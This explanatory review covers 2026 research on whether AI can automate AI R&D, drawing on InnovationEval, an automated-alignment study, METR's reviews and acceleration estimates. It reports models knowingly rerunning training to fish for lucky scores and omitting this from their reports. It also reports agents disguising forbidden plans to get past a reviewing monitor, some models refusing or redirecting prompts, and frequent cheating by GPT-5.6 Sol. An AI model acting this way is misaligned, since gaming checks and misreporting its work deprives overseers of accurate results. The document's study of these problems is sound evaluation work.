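*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which a model plans and carries out a whole research project itself. The model has to invent a better way of training language models, get it working and write it up. Its method is compared with a held-out discovery, one too recent to be in the model's training data. Any new method that improves results by as much as that discovery would count, even if it works differently.

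### A discovery the models had not seen

Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method published in January 2026. Post-training improves a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. In ordinary post-training on programming problems, the model writes a program and gets a reward if the program passes its tests. If it fails, the reward is zero, which doesn't show where the mistake was, even in a program of several hundred lines. SDPO also gives the model feedback on its attempt, such as an error message, and the model uses this to recalculate how likely each word of the attempt should have been. Training then makes the model match these better-informed predictions more closely when it has no feedback.

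Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). With a weaker starting point, they could have scored well by adding standard improvements. They had no internet access, so they could not look up SDPO. Each model had to repeat the research loop until it succeeded or gave up. People chose only the goal and how to measure it.

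Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it. For example, if the existing method solved 40% of a set of problems and SDPO solved 60%, Sol's method would solve 47%. But Sol's method also made training much slower, and a method can look better just because it trains for longer. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 43% of the problems in the example. Even this seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

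The models' own reports gave a different impression. Once they were struggling, both models repeated almost identical training runs, which let a lucky score pass for progress. Transcripts show that both models recognized this and did it anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's report left them out.

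Both reports also described in detail the supposedly new mechanisms, which did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye found the reports misleading more by omission than by falsehood. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reviewer could check every sentence and still believe the project had succeeded.

### When the models knew the answer

By the time Epoch finished its write-up, companies had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The test would not work as intended on these models, but it could still show whether knowing the idea was enough.

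GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not credit SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, abandoned it after several experiments went badly, and then presented as its main novelty a change that added little to its score. Epoch also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the published result.

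Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. The best evidence is the run in which Fable 5 had access to the paper. The other two runs are harder to interpret because the task asked for a new method. This gave a model that recognized SDPO a reason to change it, and the changes may have made it worse.

Fable 5.1's run also shows why the original failures are hard to diagnose. If a model thought of SDPO without help, but programmed it badly and dropped it after the same discouraging experiments, it would score the same as a model that never had the idea.

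*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests research judgment separately from programming ability, using eight AI R&D tasks. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent always does the programming. Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. To reach the same score, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power for their experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

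So at least one model is good at planning experiments once somebody has set the problem, which fits the idea that poor execution hurt the models' results a lot in InnovationEval. That model wasn't one of those tested in InnovationEval, though, and each TasteVal run could use at most 40 GPU-hours. The result also depends on the choice of measure. Measured by computing power saved, leading models have doubled their performance about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores show no such acceleration.

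### What one discovery can establish

InnovationEval has so far covered one discovery, a few runs and one computing budget. The models might have done better on another discovery, and a second run of the same model might have gone differently. A bigger budget might also have helped, although it did not help Codex in the ResearchArena tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The choice of comparison matters more, because many groups were looking for better post-training methods when SDPO appeared, and Epoch picked one that had succeeded. An ordinary research team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have found nothing. The result shows that two models fell short of a successful project, which is a much higher standard than a typical researcher's work.

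*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 also passed prompts to Opus 4.8 during InnovationEval, its score partly reflects the weaker model's performance.

Failing this test therefore does not prove that a model is below a threshold. Most researchers never invent anything like SDPO, so a model could replace many of them, or greatly speed up their work, without doing so either.

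### Ten safety problems with a score

Two months before Epoch's results, a study from Anthropic's fellows program was much more favorable to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

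For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behavior. The agent that proposed the method then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. All five agents could see the scores and code of every earlier attempt.

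Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result it closed. A method that left any of the tests unimproved got zero overall, and one that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward). On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, which is good evidence that the agents had found more than quirks of the tests.

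For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's summary highlights deception, where it reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The paper's corresponding chart compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea, and at least one human idea closed more than half of the gap.

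The people also could not revise their ideas after seeing results, which was a serious handicap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and they do not treat the study as a direct contest. On average the agents needed 6.4 hours of trial and error to overtake the best human idea, so their advantage probably came more from the number of attempts than from better first ideas. Starting the agents with a human idea did not change their final results.

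The study's last experiment is closer to the feedback loop that worries people about AI R&D. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, which was working to improve results on the same audit that produced both figures. The result is still notable because Opus 4.8 is the more capable model and Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples.

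### Why the results differ

The agents that succeeded used Opus 4.8, while the more capable Fable 5 gained nothing in InnovationEval. The difference in results must therefore come mostly from the tasks.

One difference is how much known methods could help. Nobody had tuned the small models against these tests, so methods from the literature could still help a lot. Of the agents' methods for sycophancy, 98% followed an approach published in 2023. This was acceptable because the task was to fix the problem by any permitted means. In InnovationEval, the baseline already included much of what the field knew, and the task required something new.

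The alignment agents also got feedback much faster. About 150 half-hour training runs come to 75 GPU-hours, a fortieth of the budget each model had in InnovationEval. The agents therefore had less compute but many chances to learn from their results. A method like SDPO needs longer training before anyone can tell whether it works, so each mistake uses more compute.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave models another task with a precise score, which was to speed up a small training run by improving the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model after each step. Fable 5 did far better than most of the other models but found no fundamentally new method. The models had no internet access in this task either, so being offline does not by itself explain Fable 5's failure in InnovationEval. In the alignment study, cutting off the internet made no detectable difference to the work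 on sycophancy, but removing the initial literature survey lowered the result from 29% to 21% of the gap. Each condition was run only once, so these figures are only suggestive.

How the agents were organized may also have mattered. Zaharia (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that research agents become anchored to their past attempts and make fewer and smaller changes as their history grows. Wiping the history and restarting from the best result so far improved scores by up to 39% compared with a single agent. The alignment agents began every attempt in a fresh session, though they kept notes. Anchoring might also partly explain why the models in InnovationEval drifted into near-identical runs, although it would not explain why they left those runs out of their reports.

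Finally, the two studies compared AI with different human baselines. The alignment agents had to beat first drafts, while the models in InnovationEval had to match a finished, published success. Sol's 15% might have looked respectable if Epoch had compared the models with untested proposals from 28 researchers.

The favorable result therefore applies to problems where progress can already be scored. The same is true of an earlier Anthropic study, in which agents looked for ways to train a model without correct answers. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they had recovered 97% of the performance that correct answers would have given. Much safety research has no such score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automating that kind of research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents don't attempt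 sabotage, because human judges would miss the errors.

### Cheating and misleading reports

Agents in the alignment study cheated as well. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated the format of a test, and eight involved disguising a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. (Some cases involved more than one of these.)

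The 2.4% is a share of methods, and each problem had about 160, so the average problem had about four flagged methods. The gap between this study and InnovationEval, where both models misreported their work, is therefore smaller than the rate suggests. The studies differ more in how much the cheating achieved. In the alignment study, real improvements were available and were usually bigger than anything luck could produce. Only one of the 39 flagged methods reached the top three for its problem, and it repeated a method that already worked. In InnovationEval there was almost no real progress, so chance accounted for much more of what the models could report.

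The true rate in the alignment study may be higher, since the monitor counted only what it detected. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Other models may cheat more often. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its own agent software.

Careful rules can prevent the simplest ways to cheat. In earlier runs at Prime Intellect, models exploited the number of samples to pass a statistical test. The company then required the average of eight runs to beat the target by a fixed margin, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries for a method with no real advantage. An AI monitor wrote hundreds of hourly reports on the new runs and found no cheating.

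Rules like this work when the result is a number. They are much less effective against a report that exaggerates how original a method is, and reading everything an agent did is slow. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, written up in dense jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed a wrong impression.

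### InnovatorBench and InnoGym

Two older tests tried to measure innovation with many tasks instead of one. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 20 tasks from research on language models. Each task started from a published paper and its code, with the paper's innovation removed, and the agent had to replace it with something that worked. The agent could use any method, unlike in replication tests, which reward following a paper faithfully. According to the summary site Papernotes, the starting code scores about 0 and the original solution about 80, which leaves room for an agent to do better than the paper.

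The agents, which used 2025 models such as GPT-5, did better at preparing data than at designing algorithms. They were impatient and managed their computing resources badly. *InnovatorBench* reports that they took more than 11 hours to reach their best scores, so a short test would have missed some of what they could do. The gap in the code also gives the agents a large hint by showing where an improvement is possible.

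InnovatorBench does not score novelty separately. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, do, using 18 problems from past competitions and from classic questions in science and engineering. They calculate two numbers for each solution s:

G(s) = V(s) − V(best known solution)

N(s) = the smallest distance D(s, h) to any known solution h

V is the solution's score on the task, so a positive performance gain G means that the solution beats every known one. N is the solution's novelty, which gets no credit if the solution breaks the task's rules or does not run. A solution with high G and high N counts as a breakthrough. High G with low N means that the solution refines existing methods, and G near zero with high N means that it uses a different method that performs about as well as the best known one.

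This improves on a single score because it separates agents that tune old methods from agents that try new ones. Some of the agents tested in 2025 proposed unusual methods, but these were too fragile to improve results, and on complex tasks the agents' solutions remained well below the best human ones.

The gain is easy to trust if the scoring program is sound. One of the novelty measure's three weaknesses is that it depends on which earlier solutions the researchers collected. If the nearest one is at a distance of 55, N is 55, but if somebody then finds a forgotten competition entry at a distance of 10, N falls to 10. More searching can lower N but never raise it, so N is at best an upper limit on how new a solution is.

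An AI system measures the distance by comparing summaries of the two methods. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, published in October 2026, found that small changes to the setup can produce very different verdicts on novelty. InnoGym's task may be easier because it compares working solutions rather than research ideas. Still, a small difference in N is weak evidence of a difference in novelty.

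The remaining weakness is that G and N are both measured for the whole solution, so the gain can come from one part and the novelty from another, even with a perfect judge. In Fable 5.1's InnovationEval entry, for example, a prominent new component contributed little to the score. To find out whether the new idea caused the improvement, someone has to remove it and rerun the experiment.

| | InnovationEval | Chen and colleagues | InnovatorBench | InnoGym |
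|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Epoch AI | The researchers | The researchers, from published papers | Past competitions and classic problems |
| What counts as success | Matching SDPO's gain over a strong baseline | Better scores on several safety tests without losing general ability | Approaching or beating the paper's solution | Beating the best known solution, or equaling it in a new way |
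| Human baseline | One published success | 30 ideas that their authors could not revise | The paper's solution | The best solution collected |
| How novelty is judged | People compare the method with earlier work and read the model's reasoning | Not required; AI ratings in side experiments | Not scored | Distance from known solutions, as rated by AI |
| Cost | 3,000 GPU-hours per model, worth thousands of dollars | About $4 per agent-hour, plus half an hour on one chip per method | More than 11 hours to reach the best score | Tasks chosen to need modest computing power |

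InnovationEval has the best protection against contamination of the four, because its answer did not exist when the tested models were trained. InnoGym uses public problems from 2018 to 2024, so a current model may have memorized good solutions to them. But SDPO was probably in the next models' training data within months, so Epoch will need a fresh discovery, a new baseline and another few thousand GPU-hours to test each new generation.

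## Staff surveys and companies' own verdicts

Developers have to decide whether each new model has crossed the threshold, usually before release, and testing every model on whole research projects is too slow and expensive. Cheaper tests can only show that a model is below the threshold. When a model scores too high for that, someone has to judge from other evidence, which in 2026 has included staff surveys, examples of the model's mistakes, and records of how employees use it.

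### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated or nearly saturated most tasks in one internal set of research tests. It scored 0.613 on a second set, based partly on scaled-down versions of the company's own projects. The designer of the second set had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not match an entry-level researcher. Because Opus 4.6 scored higher, Anthropic could no longer use those tests to rule out that it could match one, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff instead.

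The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 participants gave higher answers. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

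That summary was not quite right, because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR criticized Anthropic for counting the missing answer as negative. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

Staff also said in the survey that the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself, did not know enough about the organization to set priorities, had poor taste, and was bad at changing its plans when it learned something new. These comments are probably more useful than the vote, because Anthropic can check whether later models have the same weaknesses. Staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

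### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies four significant problems with the reasoning and three minor ones. METR rated none of them critical, its label for a problem serious enough to make it reject the conclusion.

One significant problem was the answer scale. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, the survey would have recorded 16 answers of "unlikely", though few people would call a 40% chance very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

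METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge how AI affects their work, and especially that they can predict how much a model they had hardly used could improve with better elicitation. Some answers were based on earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic speedup under human direction.

The last significant problem was that Anthropic treated AI R&D capability as an early indicator of research capability in every other dangerous field without justifying that assumption. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of models' performance in different sciences.

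The minor problems all concerned how Anthropic ran the survey. Staff could read in the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to people whose answers implied a higher risk, and these people might have felt more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure.

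The follow-ups seem to be a more serious problem than METR's rating suggests. Anthropic checked for misunderstandings only among the participants whose answers pointed to danger, nearly a third of the total. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, in a way that made the model look less capable.

METR's other minor complaint was the sample size. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in 20. So even a unanimous result would not have ruled out a sizeable minority who disagreed.

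### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had run its own tests on the model, and people outside Anthropic had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR considered helpful but not sufficient without the outside evidence. Based on the original risk report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

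This supports the verdict on one model but not the method behind it. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR came from the months after release, so a company would not have it when deciding whether to release a model. By late April, when METR sent Anthropic its final drafts, the company already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

METR recommended larger surveys with neutral wording. It also wanted Anthropic to report evidence that might give earlier warning, such as changes in its research spending and the efficiency of its algorithms.

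### Feeling faster

METR's doubts about self-reports come partly from a randomized trial that Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR published in July 2025. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each one. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from early 2025.

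Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and its early results, published in February 2026, no longer showed a slowdown. Programmers returning from the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but both 95% confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, and those were likely to be the tasks where AI helped most.

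The follow-up did not settle how much AI helps, but the original trial is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The programmers in that trial overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff had made an error of the same size in February, the doubling of productivity they reported would have been a gain of about a third. But there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools.

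If staff overestimate how useful AI is, a safety survey would overstate the model's capability and so err on the side of caution. But the wording of Anthropic's survey and its one-sided follow-ups pushed answers toward understating it. Nobody has measured either effect at Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the survey made the model look too capable or not capable enough.

### Anthropic's verdicts since February

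Anthropic has become less certain with almost every verdict:

| 2026 | What Anthropic judged | Threshold met? | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | No | Harder to rule out than for earlier models |
| April | Mythos Preview | No | Lower than for any earlier model |
| August | Models up to mid-July, including the unreleased Model 2 | No | Lower than in earlier reports |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | No | "Uncertain" |
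| 10 November | Expected future models and overall progress | Yes | None given |

The threshold itself changed in April and July, so these verdicts are not all answers to the same question.

In April, Mythos Preview outperformed the best people on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer rule anything out, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of part of the model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a new model). Anthropic argued that making staff about four times as productive would not double the pace of progress, because extra research labor has diminishing returns. This is plausible, since in Ho and Whitfill's middle case, quadrupling productivity would raise the pace by 59%, and doubling the pace would require an eightfold gain.

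Webull reported that by August AI had made Anthropic's own research "significantly faster", but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the drop in confidence to internal tests that could no longer keep up with the models.

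Anthropic had one newer test, CoBench, on which models still had room to improve. The model must find the root cause of problems that arose inside the company and that staff had already solved. Problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably are excluded. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of the problems, while Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would diagnose about 85%.

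That gap is some evidence for the verdict, but Mythos 5 scored lower on the test (50.3%) than the older Mythos Preview (54.8%), even though the selection of problems worked against the older model. Either the scores vary a lot by chance or the test fails to measure much of what makes a newer model better. The 85% mark is also a judgement, as the 0.6 mark was in February.

Staff opinion had also shifted. According to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of engineers now thought that AI could fully replace junior employees within several months. Such answers would have been an important warning under Anthropic's old threshold, but they counted for less under the new one, which required AI to replace all of the company's research staff, including the most senior.

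Anthropic described the doubling as an early warning. The company worries most about a year in which AI improves by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion, measured as the extra computing power that would have produced the same improvement. In Anthropic's example of a normal year the gain is ninefold, so a thousandfold gain would require only about three times the normal pace. A company that finds it has doubled its pace may therefore have little time left to prepare.

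The two November verdicts came a day apart, and Zinner points out that they are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other where the company's research is heading. About a week earlier, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. If the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR considers plausible, the August verdict was wrong when Anthropic published it.

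### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It announced on 6 September that it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

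Most of the published evidence concerns how much OpenAI's researchers use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight hours a person worked, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

These figures measure effort, not results. An agent can run all day and produce nothing useful, or finish a person's daily work in an hour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers had much more computing power than before.

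The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI system to classify whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, and success generally rose between January and July for both easier and harder tasks. The analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could hide many failures. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, but those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition.

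OpenAI also reports that researchers ask each other for technical help less often, and that one team stopped holding its help sessions. These changes are weak evidence by themselves, but they would be hard to explain if the agents were useless. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output, and people decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI says its measures are preliminary and that overall progress will probably rise more slowly than those measures do.

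The evidence therefore supports the fairly modest claim that agents do a large amount of bounded research work at OpenAI under supervision. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) adds that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result.

### Below High with an intern

Two months before that announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) judged that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had just replaced some of its tests. One of the old tests was becoming saturated, and another contained problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions.

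One of the new tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, did better than its predecessors but still solved only some of them. It was good at speeding up a small training run and programs for OpenAI's own chips. When it had five hours to plan and carry out the post-training of a small model, it often fell back on a narrow set of strategies.

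OpenAI also cites METR's judgement that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. But full automation is the Critical level, so this judgement doesn't show that the model was below High. METR did not consider its time-horizon measurement of Sol reliable, because the model cheated so often.

The rating and the later announcement are consistent, because High requires the equivalent of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, and an intern is less skilled than that. But by August the median researcher was already using agents every day, so most of OpenAI's researchers had an assistant of some kind, and the remaining question was how skilled it was. OpenAI's description of the new tests gives no score that would count as High, which leaves the company a lot of room for judgement.

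GPT-6 Astra came out three days before the intern announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that model gives a rating for cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judged results, so research there was not fully automated, but that does not settle whether Astra had reached High for self-improvement.

Google DeepMind relies more on test scores. It sets "alert thresholds" below its capability levels, so that a model should trigger a closer look before it becomes dangerous. In November 2025 it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached either of its levels for AI R&D. That verdict is now a year old and is weak evidence about the company's newer models.

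### Companies as their own judges

A company that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold has a conflict of interest. A positive verdict can bring expensive security work, outside scrutiny and delays, but sounding advanced can attract investors and staff. OpenAI's position in September served both interests, because it could announce an automated intern while its latest published self-improvement rating, for GPT-5.6, was below High. This does not show that either statement was dishonest. Anthropic also had mixed interests when it declared its threshold met in a filing for a share offering, since rapid progress appeals to investors but the law penalizes companies that mislead them.

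The companies have reasonable arguments for making the first judgement themselves. They know their research best and can watch a model at work for weeks before anyone outside can use it. Outsiders could not have assessed Model 2 without Anthropic's help. Outside reviewers also have gaps in their knowledge. METR, for example, lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI R&D is a good early indicator for weapons research. Publishing all the evidence could help competitors speed up their own research.

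The companies' record gives some support to these arguments. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had passed the 0.6 mark and that five employees had initially given worrying answers. It also let METR publish a critical review without removing anything, although it had the right to veto it. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and publish their progress towards self-improving AI. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its rivals to take their thresholds seriously but not literally. He thinks they would find a way around a threshold if crossing it seemed harmless, and would respond to an obvious danger even if no model had technically crossed one. That may lead to sensible decisions, but it makes it hard for outsiders to hold a company to its thresholds.

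None of these arguments means that the company must make the final judgement, because an outside reviewer can see confidential evidence under an agreement not to reveal it. The terms of that agreement can greatly affect what the reviewer publishes. For a joint study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let each company approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but gave none of them editorial control. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of what that evidence showed.

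## Measuring the pace of progress inside a company

Surveys and tests of single models give only indirect evidence of the pace of research. In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to measure that pace directly and then to estimate how much of any acceleration AI had caused.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free access to their models.

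Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the estimate between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying it also saw forecasts for a future model and measurements from both main stages of training. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

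The evidence Anthropic removed from the public version included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Publishing it might not have settled much. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together.

Bot Mutiny lists some awkward facts that METR disclosed. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. That division matters for explaining the acceleration, because moving chips from safety work to capabilities would speed up capabilities without any help from AI.

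### From a slope to an acceleration factor

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In its simplest form,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C−D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, so the index can link old models tested on easy benchmarks to new ones tested on hard benchmarks.

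When each model's C is plotted against its date, the slope of the line is the number of points gained per year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, gives slopes of 15.5 points a year before the change and 28.8 after it, based on Anthropic's earlier data. The acceleration factor is the second slope divided by the first, which is 1.86.

METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate, which left out the newest unreleased models, was about 1.7. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

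The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data gave factors from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A single jump can also look like a faster pace. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year, then launches a larger family of models that adds 10 points once. It gains 25 points that year, which looks like a 1.7-fold speedup, then 15 again the year after. Mythos Preview did start a new family. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump with Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. METR argues in its assessment against a jump alone,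 so some acceleration probably remains, but the graph has too few models to determine how much.

### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025.

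That percentage matters because Anthropic's policy compares the company's pace with what it would have been without AI. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, the added pace is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that, the company would still have reached 1.18 times the earlier pace without it:

| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Pace without AI, relative to the earlier pace | Actual pace, relative to the pace without AI |
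|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 |

Nobody can observe the middle column, because there is no second Anthropic that works without AI. Even for individual programmers, a comparison group that works without AI is now hard to find. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, blame their unreliable results mainly on people who refused to work without AI. They had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and they could not reliably measure the time of people running several agents at once. METR's later pilot avoided the need for a group without AI only by comparing two models with each other.

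Computing power for experiments complicates the 80% further. METR ruled out *training* compute, the power that goes into building a model, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles research labor and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles. Doubling labor alone would raise progress by only 46%, so Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. But the company might have bought the extra chips only because AI gave its researchers more to test. Whether AI "caused" the acceleration from those chips depends on what Anthropic would have done without AI help, which its threshold does not specify.

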